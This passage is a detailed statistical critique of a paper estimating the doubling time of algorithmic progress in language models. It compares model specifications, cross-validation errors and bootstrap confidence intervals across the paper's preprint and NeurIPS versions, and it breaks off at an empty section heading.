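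*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a rough idea of how important data might be on other measures. It discusses nanochat, a small open training project that matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks at about one six-hundredth of the cost. Its author guesses that better data contributed a factor of 8 and better learning algorithms a factor of 5, and attributes the rest to cheaper hardware and more efficient code. These factors cannot be used to divide up β_year, because they are guesses chosen to multiply to 600 and because the training text that helps on these tasks differs from the text that helps on a Wikipedia perplexity test.

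### Dividing the credit between scale and algorithms

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate how much of the improvement in language models came from algorithms, which a doubling time does not show. Erdil and Besiroglu had used the same method for image classifiers.

An example with invented numbers shows why an average is needed. Suppose an old model has a perplexity of 100. Scaling alone would lower it to 50, better algorithms alone would lower it to 80, and the two together would lower it to 40. Counting scaling first credits it with 50 of the 60 points of improvement. Counting algorithms first credits them with 20 points and scaling with the remaining 40. The Shapley value for scaling is the average of 50 and 40, or 45 points, which is 75% of the improvement. Algorithms get the other 25%.

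The real calculation has four factors: parameters, data, and how efficiently models use each. The factors can be switched from the older model's values to the newer model's in 24 different orders. A factor's share is its average effect on predicted perplexity over these orders. The table shows six of the 12 pairs of models that Ho and colleagues compared. It omits the efficiency of parameter use because that factor's share was almost always zero. RNN stands for recurrent neural network, and LSTM is an improved kind of recurrent network.

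| Older and newer model | More parameters | More data | More efficient use of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% |
| RNN (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 54.8% | 24.0% | 21.7% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 (2021) | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% |

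Ho and colleagues summarise the results by saying that 60–95% of the gains came from scaling and 5–40% from algorithms. The first row falls slightly outside these ranges. The summary is the same as in their preprint, where algorithms accounted for 41% of the gains for that pair, so they probably did not update it when the table changed.

The range shows how much the shares vary between pairs, not their margin of error. The 12 pairs reuse the same few models, and every share comes from a single set of coefficients. A different split between α_year and β_year, or a different exponent, would change all the shares together. Ho and colleagues call the shares illustrative and say they only weakly support the view that scaling mattered more.

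Algorithms account for a smaller share of the improvement in the later comparisons, as they did for image classifiers, but again this is not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. Elapsed time explains part of the decline, since the two models in the pair with the smallest share are only a year apart. Ho and colleagues attribute most of the decline to faster growth in compute, especially around 2018 and 2019. They also tested whether the rate of algorithmic progress changed by letting it differ before and after a chosen year. The only clear difference was at the start of 2017, and progress was faster afterwards, which does not fit the idea that it had begun to stall.

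### The 22,000-fold extrapolation

The paper estimates that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. This figure is an extrapolation from the pooled doubling time of 7.5 months. Nine years is 108 months, which gives 108/7.5 = 14.4 doublings, and 2^14.4 is about 22,000.

Because the exponent is so large, the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. The abstract's doubling time of eight months would give about 12,000, and the 6.1 months from the preferred specification would give over 200,000. The slow end of the pooled range, 22.5 months, would give 28.

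Ho and colleagues compared this gain with growth in physical compute and concluded that physical compute accounted for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. Their figures for physical compute are inconsistent. The text gives a doubling time of about six months, which implies growth by a factor of 260,000 over nine years, but it also gives a factor of about a million, and the accompanying plot shows 17 million. Physical compute's share is about 55% with the lowest figure, 58% with a million and 62% with the highest. Its share is larger than that of algorithms in every case, but by a modest margin that a shorter doubling time for algorithms could reverse.

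They also point out that they do not observe a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data. We would expect this even if the estimate were right, because observing such a gain would require a 2014 model trained with an enormous amount of compute for its time. But the estimate therefore depends on the equation holding far outside the range where anyone has tested it.

The data allow some direct comparisons over shorter periods. Ho and colleagues compared the compute used by models that matched the perplexity of an earlier one. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later transformer, it halved every 16.6 months. If these rates had held for nine years, the total gain would be about 600-fold for Megatron-LM and 90-fold for ALiBi. Ho and colleagues do not rely on these comparisons because each involves only a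 handful of models and depends on the chosen target. Both rates of improvement are much slower than the main estimate, though, and calculating them requires no assumption about how loss depends on parameters and data.

The fitted coefficients give an even stranger result for data alone. Over nine years, effective data grow by a factor of exp(1.267 × 9), or about 89,000. By this reckoning, a 2023 model could learn as much from 11 tokens as a 2014 model of the same size learned from a million. The underlying estimate is a 29% reduction in the data penalty over those nine years, which is quite plausible. Converting that reduction into an amount of data produces the enormous factor because, with an exponent of 0.030, it takes 89,000 times as much data to reduce the penalty by 29%.

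Ho and colleagues add that the extrapolation ignores how the value of an innovation changes with scale. Some techniques help small models but become useless for large ones, while others do little until a model is large. They say their work gives no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one, and Epoch AI repeats this warning in its summary of the paper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates the gains from individual innovations. It puts the total gain for the same period at 3,360-fold and attributes most of it to changes whose benefit depends on scale.

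## Choosing among the candidate equations

Ho and colleagues compared 15 specifications and used their preferred one for the main estimate. The specifications differ in which terms change with time, which coefficients depend on the benchmark, and whether the scaling exponents can vary. The comparison gives good evidence that a time term improves predictions, but very little evidence about whether progress came from better use of parameters or of data. The doubling time depends heavily on which it was.

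### How the comparison worked

Ho and colleagues fitted each specification at six strengths of regularisation, which makes 90 combinations. They used L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty to the average squared residual:

penalty = δ·(|θ_1| + |θ_2| + …)

Here the θs are the coefficients and δ is the penalty strength, set to 0, 0.001, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. This kind of penalty tends to set weakly supported coefficients to exactly zero, which is probably why some of the benchmark adjustments in the preferred specification are 0.000.

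The absolute values of the preferred specification's ten coefficients sum to 2.2. If the penalty covers all ten, it is about 0.006 at a strength of 0.0025, compared with an average squared error of roughly 0.047. At the highest strength, the penalty is 0.044, nearly as large as the error.

They then scored each combination by leave-one-out cross-validation. With about 200 language models, this takes around 18,000 fits. For each specification, they kept the strength with the lowest cross-validation error.

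These scores somewhat overstate predictive accuracy. When the fit leaves out one model, it usually keeps others from the same paper, whose similar residuals make the missing model easier to predict. Leaving out a whole paper at a time would be a stricter test. Keeping the best of six scores also favours specifications whose scores vary a lot.

### The candidates

The simplest specification with progress in both inputs has six coefficients:

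L = exp[a − α_year·t − α·ln(N/N_0)] + exp[b − β_year·t − β·ln(D/D_0)]

This is specification 1. Most of the others either remove one of the year coefficients or let some of the coefficients differ between WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Letting a coefficient differ by benchmark replaces it with three, one for each benchmark. The preferred specification, number 7, lets the constants a and b differ in this way.

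Specification 12 is called "Hicks-neutral", an economics term for technical progress that leaves the relative value of the inputs unchanged. It multiplies both penalties by the same factor, exp(−α_year·t), so they shrink at the same rate. Efficiency grows at the rate g_N = α_year/α for parameters and g_D = α_year/β for data, so it grows faster for the input with the smaller exponent. Ho and colleagues describe the specification as giving both inputs an equal gain in efficiency, which is true only if α = β.

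The table gives the lowest cross-validation error for each specification in the two versions of the paper. Specifications 16 and 17 have no time term and serve as a baseline.

| No. | Assumption | Coefficients | Error, NeurIPS version | Error, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Progress in both inputs, all coefficients shared | 6 | 0.0476 | 0.0523 |
| 2 | As 1, progress in data only | 5 | 0.0505 | 0.0537 |
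| 3 | As 1, progress in parameters only | 5 | 0.0473 | 0.0522 |
| 4 | As 1, α_year differs by benchmark | 8 | 0.0462 | 0.0511 |
| 5 | As 1, β_year differs by benchmark | 8 | 0.0446 | 0.0500 |
| 6 | As 1, both year coefficients differ by benchmark | 10 | 0.0452 | 0.0502 |
| 7 | Progress in both inputs, constants differ by benchmark (preferred) | 10 | 0.0468 | 0.0486 |
| 8 | As 7, progress in data only | 9 | 0.0467 | 0.0487 |
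| 9 | As 7, progress in parameters only | 9 | 0.0461 | 0.0493 |
| 10 | As 7, year coefficients also differ by benchmark | 14 | 0.0422 | 0.0485 |
| 11 | As 10, exponents also differ by benchmark | 18 | 0.0440 | 0.0510 |
| 12 | As 7, both penalties shrink at the same rate | 9 | 0.0457 | 0.0490 |
| 13 | As 7, separate exponents for transformers | 12 | 0.0438 | 0.0501 |
| 14 | As 7, drifting exponents instead of year coefficients | 10 | 0.0514 | 0.0630 |
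| 15 | As 7, drifting exponents as well as year coefficients | 12 | 0.0461 | 0.0486 |
| 16 | As 7, no time term | 8 | 0.0629 | 0.0631 |
| 17 | As 13, no time term | 10 | 0.0567 | 0.0641 |

Ho and colleagues plotted the doubling times for most of the 15 candidates but published a number only for specification 7. The pooled estimate ranges from 1.7 to 22.5 months.

### Where the progress acts

Adding the two coefficients for year to specification 16 gives specification 7 and lowers the error by 26%, from 0.0629 to 0.0468. The reduction was 23% in the preprint. Later models therefore have a lower loss than their size and data would predict, and the pattern is regular enough to help predict the loss of models outside the fit.

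The time term accounts for only a small part of the variation between models. The published errors imply that specification 16, which has no time term, explains about 88% of the variance in loss, compared with 91% for specification 7. Most of the variation comes from parameters, data and the choice of benchmark, and the rate of progress is estimated from the small part that remains.

Specifications 7, 8, 9 and 12 differ only in what they attribute algorithmic progress to, and they predict about equally well. Their errors range from 0.0457 to 0.0468 in the NeurIPS version and from 0.0486 to 0.0493 in the preprint. The preferred specification attributes all the progress to data, but a specification that attributes all of it to parameters does just as well.

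A rough calculation shows that the gaps between these four specifications mean little. If there are 200 models, the prediction errors are normally distributed, and the errors of two specifications have a correlation of 0.98, the difference between their average squared errors has a standard error of about 0.0013. That is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four. For specifications 7 and 16, a correlation of 0.85 would give a standard error of about 0.004, and the gap between them is nearly four times that. Real errors depart from these assumptions, and models from the same paper are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

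The choice matters much more for the doubling time. Keeping the preferred exponents fixed, we can assign the yearly drop of 0.081 nats for the smallest WikiText-103 model to the two penalties in different ways:

| Where the yearly drop comes from | Corresponding specification | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Data penalty only | 8 | 6.8 months |
| Both penalties, at the same percentage rate | 12 | 10.5 months |
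| Parameter penalty only | 9 | 21 months |

These are illustrations, because each specification has its own fitted exponents. But they show how equations that make almost the same predictions can give doubling times that differ by a factor of three.

Some of the comparisons favour progress in parameters, although the preferred coefficients imply the opposite. When all the benchmarks share the same constants, specification 3 (parameters only) has a lower error than specification 2 (data only) in both versions of the paper. With separate constants, the parameters-only equation does slightly better in the NeurIPS version, while the data-only equation does slightly better in the preprint. Strong regularisation also hurts the data-only equations more. At a strength of 0.02, specification 8 has an error of 0.0501 and specification 9 has 0.0469. These results are a good reason not to treat the preferred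 split as a finding, though they are not strong evidence for progress in parameters.

In their summary of the preprint, Ho and colleagues say they are very uncertain about the best way to model algorithmic progress. They say the specifications they tried are compatible with a wide range of rates, and that the range will be hard to narrow without much more and better data.

### Why they chose specification 7

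Specification 10 had the lowest error in both versions. Ho and colleagues preferred specification 7 because it predicts essentially as well, has fewer coefficients, and gives a single rate of progress instead of one for each benchmark. They say it has two fewer coefficients, but it has four fewer in the published equations.

In the preprint, the chosen equation predicted essentially as well as specification 10, with errors of 0.0486 and 0.0485. That claim is harder to defend for the NeurIPS version, which corrected mistakes in the dataset and refitted all the equations. Specification 10 now has a 10% lower error than the chosen equation, and the gap is more than a quarter of the improvement from including a time term at all.

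Specification 7 also fell from second to eleventh among the 15 candidates. Ho and colleagues still write in the main text that it outperforms specifications 13 to 15, but in the new results it beats only specification 14. A plot in the same paper ranks specification 7 fifth by error, so the plot and the published errors probably come from different runs. Ho and colleagues also report a regularisation strength of 0.0025 for their core specification. This strength was the best of the six in the preprint but is the worst in the new results, with an error of 0.0484.

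Specification 7 is still a defensible choice. Its new rank exaggerates its weakness, because the specifications in the middle of the ranking have very similar scores. Specification 13 rose from eighth place to second and specification 11 from tenth to third, which suggests that modest corrections to the data can reorder most of the list. But cross-validation did not single out specification 7, and the stronger argument for it is that it can be used to answer the paper's question.

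That question makes sense only if there is a single rate to estimate. If algorithms helped more on one benchmark than on another, the estimate from specification 7 would be an average of the two rates, weighted by the number of models tested on each benchmark and the spread of their dates. Specification 10 predicts better, possibly because the rates really differ.

They could also mean that the extra year coefficients reflect something else. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 have the same test text, so any difference between their year coefficients must come from their different vocabularies and training sets, or from the kinds of model that researchers tested on each. For example, if researchers gradually stopped testing their best models on one benchmark, the measured rate of progress on that benchmark would slow even if algorithms kept improving.

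### Good predictions and wrong coefficients

Cross-validation tests how well an equation predicts the loss of models left out of the fit. An equation can do this well and still give the wrong doubling time, because the doubling time depends on how much the loss would have changed if a developer had used newer algorithms with the same parameters and data, or more compute with the same algorithms.

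Cross-validation cannot detect an equation that attributes gains from scaling to better algorithms, or the reverse, partly because scaling and algorithmic improvement happened over the same period. The models left out of the fit follow the same pattern as the ones included.

Another reason is that important causes may be missing from the data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that part of a model's algorithmic quality is unobserved, and that developers may choose how much compute to use partly based on it. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, those models will have a low loss partly because of their methods, but the regression will attribute all of it to size. The inflated size coefficient helps predict the loss of other models from the same population, so it will improve the cross-validation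 score, but it overstates how much a given developer would gain by adding parameters.

A variant of the preferred specification shows how strange the coefficients can become. To estimate the contribution of the transformer, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by an extra factor, which came out at about 0.95. This takes one of the most important innovations of the period out of the time trend, so we would expect the remaining progress to be slower. The new coefficients instead imply a doubling time of about 3.4 months:

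g_N = −0.048/0.117 = −0.41

g_D = 0.052/0.018 = 2.89

T_C = 0.693/(2.89 − 0.41) = 0.28 years

Taken literally, the coefficients imply that effective parameters shrink by a third each year while effective data grow 18-fold. Adding one plausible term can halve the doubling time by changing how the fit divides progress between the two penalties. However, 3.4 months is not a serious estimate of progress without the transformer, because it comes from a single set of very uncertain coefficients.

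### Exponents that differ or drift

The year coefficients represent better algorithms as equivalent to a larger budget. But a new algorithm could also increase the scaling exponent, so that loss falls faster as the budget grows. Progress would then help developers with large budgets more. In the equation, an increase in β multiplies ln(D/D_0), so its effect is zero for a model trained on the smallest dataset and grows with dataset size.

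#### Transformers and other architectures

Specification 13 gives transformers their own exponents. In the preprint this made predictions slightly worse, but in the NeurIPS version it lowered the error from 0.0468 to 0.0438. Separate exponents help more without a time term, lowering the error from 0.0629 in specification 16 to 0.0567 in specification 17. That reduction is almost 40% as large as the one from adding year coefficients.

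Part of this may be another effect of time, because almost all the transformers are from the later years. Separate exponents can therefore capture a trend unrelated to architecture. Specification 13 has both kinds of term and still improves on specification 7. The new results therefore give some support to a real difference in exponents, although the two versions of the paper have conflicting results.

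Splitting the dataset by architecture would separate the effect of architecture from that of time more directly. Ho and colleagues fitted the preferred specification only to non-transformer models, but this left about half the data. The 90% interval for the doubling time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months, where a negative value means efficiency got worse. This interval is too wide to determine whether the older architectures were improving at the same rate as the field as a whole.

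#### The logarithm of the year

Specifications 14 and 15 let the exponents change gradually:

α(Y) = α + α_rate·ln Y and β(Y) = β + β_rate·ln Y

Specification 14 has no year coefficients, so it allows progress only through drift in the exponents. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues found that it predicted no better than an equation with no progress, with errors of 0.0630 and 0.0631. The fitted values of α_rate and β_rate were only about 0.001 to 0.01. In specification 15, which allows both forms of progress, the year coefficients accounted for most of the progress. They concluded that progress through drift in the exponents was negligible, and the NeurIPS version repeats this conclusion.

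The problem is what Y means. Both versions of the paper define it only as the year. Elsewhere in the equations they subtract a reference year, writing Y − Y_0, but here they do not. If Y is the calendar year, then over the whole period the logarithm changes by

ln 2023 − ln 2012 = 7.6123 − 7.6069 = 0.0054

A β_rate of 0.01 would change the exponent by only about 0.00005 in 11 years, which is negligible. Raising the data exponent from 0.03 to 0.04 would require a β_rate of about 1.8. Since ln Y is already 7.6 at the start, the constant β would then have to be about −13.9 to offset the product of β_rate and ln Y.

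Regularisation penalises such large coefficients heavily. At the weakest positive strength, 0.001, these two would add about 0.016 to the quantity that the fit minimises, which is as much as the whole reduction in error from adding a time term. The drift in this example is also small. For a model with 300,000 times the smallest amount of data, the exponent would have to rise by about 0.03, three times as much as it does here, to match the progress in the preferred specification. The test could hardly have detected even a large drift.

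The NeurIPS results fit this explanation. Without regularisation, specification 14 has an error of 0.0514 and achieves about 70% of the improvement that the year coefficients give. At every positive regularisation strength, its error rises to between 0.063 and 0.064, about the same as with no time term. The claim that drifting exponents perform no better than an equation without progress therefore holds only for the regularised fits. In the preprint, the unregularised fit did no better than the others, perhaps because coefficients on such different scales were hard to optimise.

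If Y instead means years since the start of the period, coefficients of this size would not be negligible. The logarithm would change by about 2.4 between the first year and the eleventh, so a β_rate of 0.01 would raise the data exponent by 0.024, compared with a fitted exponent of only 0.030.

The published equations and the pattern of errors both suggest that Y is the calendar year, and the code in Epoch AI's public repository would show whether this is right. A better test for changing exponents would replace ln Y with t, or centre ln Y on its average, so that a moderate drift in the exponents needs only moderate coefficients. Until someone runs that test, the fits are not good evidence against changing exponents. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports gains that depend on scale, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that they do change.

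### Irreducible loss, vocabulary and training data

Ho and colleagues also checked the preferred specification by changing it in ways that have little to do with where progress acts in the equation. The table gives the median doubling time from each check, with the 90% or 95% interval they reported from bootstrap refits.

| Change to the preferred specification | Doubling time, months | Interval, months |
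|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%), 2.6 to 14.8 (95%) |
| Irreducible loss for each benchmark | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 (90%) |
| Term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 (90%) |
| All tokens processed, models with unknown passes excluded | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 (95%) |
| All tokens processed, unknown passes set to one | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 (95%) |
| Repeated tokens discounted, models with unknown passes excluded | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 (95%) |
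| Repeated tokens discounted, unknown passes set to one | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 (95%) |

#### Irreducible loss

The irreducible loss, E, might have little effect on the doubling time because it changes the estimated effects of time and compute by about the same proportion. Suppose a model has a loss of 4.0, a year of progress lowers it by 0.08, and doubling compute lowers it by 0.04. With E set to zero, these are reductions of 2% and 1%. If E is 1.7, only 2.3 nats are reducible, and the reductions are 3.5% and 1.7% of that amount. Both the year coefficients and the exponents must be larger, but a year is still worth two doublings. This argument works well for models with similar losses. Over a wide range of losses, E also changes the shape of the curve, and the changes in the coefficients and exponents may not cancel.

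The fit is a weak test of this because an L1 penalty tends to set E to zero when the data contain little information about it, leaving an equation close to the original. A better check would be to fix E at a plausible positive value and refit the other coefficients.

#### Vocabulary size

The vocabulary check adds γ·ln V to the predicted loss, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The logarithm is a natural choice because a model that guesses at random among V tokens has a loss of ln V. Typical vocabularies have about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103.

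The extra term barely changed the cross-validation error, which was 0.0463 at best. In the preprint, it also changed the doubling time only slightly, from 8.4 months to 8.0. But the benchmark constants in specification 7 already account for most of the difference between these vocabularies, and few models have an unusual vocabulary for their benchmark, so the check is only weak evidence about the one-off switch to pieces of words.

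#### What counts as training data

The definition of training data matters more. Many early models were trained on repeated passes through a small dataset, while later ones were often trained on a single pass through a much larger one. Counting every pass increases D for the early models and makes the growth in data over time look smaller. The fit then probably attributes more of the improvement to the year, which would explain why the doubling time falls from 6.1 months to 3.0.

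The coefficients behind this estimate are hard to believe. Those for parameters (−0.090 and 0.168) and data (0.070 and 0.018) imply that effective parameters shrink by about 40% a year while effective data grow nearly 50-fold.

Ho and colleagues cite research that found the benefit of repeated tokens drops considerably after about four passes, which is a good reason to discount them. Discounting them gives a doubling time close to the original, but this relies on guessing that about 100 models with an unknown number of passes made only one. Making the same guess but counting all tokens gives an interval that includes negative values, so that fit shows no statistically significant progress.

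Cross-validation does not show which of these definitions is better either. Specification 20, which modifies specification 7 to account for the number of passes, had an error of 0.0456 in the NeurIPS version and 0.0494 in the preprint. It did slightly better than specification 7 in one version and slightly worse in the other.

### Testing for a change in the rate

All the candidates with year coefficients assume that these coefficients stay constant from 2012 to 2023. To test this, Ho and colleagues gave the preferred specification an extra variable that equals 0 for models published before the start of a chosen year and 1 for later models. This allows a different doubling time in each period. They repeated the test for each year from 2016 to 2020.

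The median doubling time was shorter after the cut-off in all five tests, by a large amount for 2017 and a small amount for the other years. The paper found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but warned that the test had too little data to rule out a smaller change.

The shortage of models from before 2017 is a more likely explanation for the 2017 result than the transformer, which researchers introduced that year. With so few early models, a handful of unusual results could make early progress look slow. The earliest transformer of the usual language-model type in the dataset is from 2018, so a cut-off at the start of that year separates the periods before and after these models more cleanly. If the transformer had caused the change, the change should appear at least as clearly with that cut-off, but it does not. The five tests also use mostly the same models, so five differences in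 the same direction are much weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

A one-off jump, such as the switch to splitting text into pieces of words, can also look like a change in the rate of progress. Telling the two apart would require an equation with a term for each, and probably many more models from the early years.

The estimated rate rises slightly with a cut-off in 2018, which makes a sharp slowdown after the transformer less likely. A moderate slowdown would be hard to see in data this noisy. The test ends in 2023, so it cannot detect later changes.

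## How the confidence intervals are computed, and why they changed

The confidence intervals for language models' doubling times were already wide, and they widened further when Ho and colleagues revised their paper. For the preferred specification, the 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months in the preprint and 2.4 to 14.8 months in the NeurIPS version. Most of the widening was at the fast end, where the implied efficiency gain rose from 6-fold to 32-fold per year.

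### The bootstrap procedure

Ho and colleagues calculate the intervals with a bootstrap, which works as follows:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the original one, allowing repeats. On average it contains about 63% of the original language models, some of them more than once.
2. Refit the equation to the new dataset, keeping the specification and the regularisation strength the same.
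3. Convert the new coefficients to a doubling time, T_C = ln 2/(α_year/α + β_year/β).
4. Repeat these steps 100 times and sort the doubling times.
5. Report the middle value as the estimate. For a 90% interval, cut off the lowest and highest 5% of the values. For a 95% interval, cut off 2.5% at each end.

As in the fit on image classifiers, each end of a 95% interval depends on only two or three refits. The third-lowest of 100 random draws can easily fall anywhere from the 0.6th to the 7th percentile of the underlying distribution, so the endpoints are rough estimates. The NeurIPS version gives the fast end of the preferred specification's interval as 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 in another. Ho and colleagues could have run more refits, since they ran 1,000 to plot the year coefficients.

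The interval describes how much the estimate would vary if researchers had published a different sample of similar models. It assumes that the equation is correct and that the models are independent of each other.

### Two uncertain coefficients with a clearer sum

In the preprint, Ho and colleagues estimated α_year at 0.004, with a 95% interval of −0.058 to 0.032, and β_year at 0.036, with an interval of −0.002 to 0.080. Both intervals include zero, so neither coefficient was statistically significant. The data are compatible with no progress in the use of parameters, and also with no progress in the use of data. Yet the interval for the doubling time of effective compute, 4.5 to 14.3 months, excludes zero progress.

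This is possible because the two coefficients are negatively correlated across the refits, so their errors partly cancel in the sum of the two growth rates. The variance of a sum shows how much this matters:

Var(g_N + g_D) = Var(g_N) + Var(g_D) + 2·Cov(g_N, g_D)

The preprint's coefficients give g_N = 0.06 and g_D = 0.90, which sum to 0.96. If we hold the exponents fixed, the standard errors are about 0.31 and 0.58. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, their sum has a standard error of 0.65 and is not significant. With a correlation of −0.8, the standard error falls to 0.38 and the sum is significant. The preprint does not report the correlation, and the exponents vary between refits too, so −0.8 is only an illustration.

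The NeurIPS version again states that neither coefficient is significant at the 5% level. It gives only 90% intervals for them, and the interval for β_year, 0.017 to 0.082, excludes zero.

### The line in the plot is not the zero-growth line

To illustrate the correlation, Ho and colleagues plotted the year coefficients from 1,000 refits and drew the line α_year + β_year = 0. In the preprint, 95.2% of the refits were to the right of this line, and in the NeurIPS version 94.9% were. It is tempting to read these figures as the share of refits that show progress, but effective compute stops growing on a different line:

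α_year/α + β_year/β = 0

With the NeurIPS exponents of 0.083 and 0.030, effective compute grows whenever β_year is greater than −0.36·α_year. Suppose a refit has α_year = −0.05 and β_year = 0.04. The sum is −0.01, which puts the refit to the left of the plotted line, but the growth rates are −0.60 and 1.33, so effective compute doubles every 11.4 months. The same thing happens in one published fit, for which Ho and colleagues counted all tokens processed and left out models with an unknown number of passes. Its year coefficients of −0.090 and 0.070 sum to less than zero, yet they imply a doubling time of 2.5 months.

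A model's predicted loss falls each year by α_year·P + β_year·Q, where P is its parameter penalty and Q its data penalty. The plotted line, α_year + β_year = 0, therefore marks where the loss stops falling for a model whose two penalties are equal. In the preferred specification, the smallest WikiText-103 model has nearly equal penalties of 2.47 and 2.21. With the invented year coefficients above, its loss would rise by about 0.035 nats a year, although the formula for effective compute gives rapid progress. That formula assumes that developers split compute optimally, which in this fit requires a data penalty almost three times as large as the parameter penalty.

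So whether a refit shows progress can depend on which model we consider. We can't tell from the plot how often this happens, because each refit also has its own exponents and penalties. A histogram of the growth rates would be easier to interpret.

### Negative doubling times

A doubling time is a poor way to express slow or uncertain progress, because it is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. As the growth rate approaches zero, the doubling time grows without limit, and it changes sign when growth becomes negative:

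| Growth of effective compute, per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 16.6 |
| 0.1 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 832 |
| −0.01 | −832 |
| −0.1 | −83 |
| −1.0 | −8.3 |

Growth rates of 0.01 and −0.01 are practically the same, but the first gives a large positive doubling time and the second a large negative one. This matters when some refits have negative growth, because the bootstrap sorts doubling times rather than growth rates.

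When Ho and colleagues fitted the preferred specification only to non-transformer models, the 90% interval for the doubling time was −11.7 to 8.0 months. A doubling time near zero means extremely fast growth or extremely fast decline. Read literally, the interval therefore includes growth above 1.04 a year and decline faster than 0.71 a year, but excludes the moderate rates in between. It leaves out a doubling time of one year, for example, which is plausible. It also implies that only about a tenth of the refits gave a rate in this moderate range.

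The preprint gave a 95% interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months for the same subset, with a median of 8.8. This interval is much wider than −11.7 to 8.0, but width in months is a very poor measure of uncertainty once an interval includes zero.

Negative doubling times also distort the median. Suppose efficiency gets worse in 10 of 100 refits. These refits belong after the slowest positive results, but sorting by doubling time puts them before the fastest. The reported median is then about the 40th-shortest of the 90 positive doubling times instead of about the 50th, which makes progress look faster. This may partly explain the very short median of 1.7 months in the fit that counted all tokens processed and set unknown passes to one, since its interval also includes negative values.

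A simple remedy is to take the median and percentiles of the growth rate first and convert them afterwards. Both orders give essentially the same answer when every refit has a positive growth rate. If some refits have negative growth rates, the interval for the growth rate includes zero, which is easy to understand.

### Models from the same paper

If m models from one paper have residuals with a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information about the average as

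m/(1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent models. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.45 for ρ, three models from one paper are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and the 14 models from the largest contributor are worth only about 2. The limit of three models per paper therefore loses little information of this kind, and it stops a few large papers from dominating the fit. It doesn't remove the correlation among the models that remain. If the bootstrap draws models one at a time, the intervals will still be somewhat too narrow.

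The alternative fit keeps every model, estimates ρ together with the other coefficients, and gives less weight to an error that all the models in a paper share. It still treats different papers as independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same research group or build on the same code.

In the preprint, this fit gave a doubling time of 8.1 months, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 13.8, close to the main estimate of 8.4. In the NeurIPS version, it gave 4.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 9.9, compared with 6.1 months and an interval of 3.3 to 11.3 for the main fit. Both times, the interval was wider relative to the estimate than in the main fit, mainly because its lower end fell. Ho and colleagues consider these results consistent with their main ones, but the overlap between the intervals is only weak support for this. The two fits use mostly the same models, so they should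 agree much more closely than fits to separate samples would.

The coefficients suggest where the very fast doubling times come from. The table compares three fits from the NeurIPS version, using the smallest WikiText-103 model at the reference date:

| Fit | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss | g_N | g_D | Doubling time from the coefficients, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
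| Preferred specification | 2.47 | 2.21 | 4.67 | −0.01 | 1.27 | 6.6 |
| With an extra factor for transformers | 1.43 | 3.27 | 4.70 | −0.41 | 2.89 | 3.4 |
| With correlated errors | 1.43 | 3.28 | 4.71 | −0.43 | 3.00 | 3.2 |

The three fits give almost the same predicted loss (before the extra factor, which lowers it by about 5% for transformers), but the two faster ones shift about one nat of it from the parameter penalty to the data penalty. They also have smaller data exponents, so the same improvement in loss corresponds to a much larger increase in effective data.

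Many of the bootstrap refits probably involve the same trade-off. In the preprint, the 95% interval for the smallest model's parameter penalty ran from 1.0 to 3.3 nats. The fast end of the doubling-time interval may therefore reflect the difficulty of dividing the loss between two terms more than the chance that algorithms improved that quickly.

### What changed between the two versions

The preprint gives 95% confidence intervals, while the NeurIPS version mostly gives 90% intervals, which makes the two sets hard to compare. A footnote in the NeurIPS version's appendix gives the 95% intervals for the two main estimates.

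| Doubling time, months | Preprint, 95% | NeurIPS version, 90% | NeurIPS version, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (3.3 to 11.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Pooled estimate | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (1.7 to 22.5) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Correlated errors | 8.1 (2.9 to 13.8) | 4.5 (1.5 to 9.9) | not given |
| Irreducible loss included | 8.8 (4.2 to 18.7) | 5.4 (2.4 to 10.8) | not given |
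| All tokens processed, unknown passes set to one | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | not given | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Repeated tokens discounted, unknown passes set to one | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | not given | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

At the same confidence level, the interval for the preferred specification is wider in the NeurIPS version than in the preprint. The published 90% interval looks narrower because the preprint used a higher confidence level. The medians from the checks, which are variations on the preferred specification, are also more spread out. They range from 1.7 to 5.8 months in the NeurIPS version, compared with 8.1 to 9.2 months in the preprint.

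#### The stated reasons

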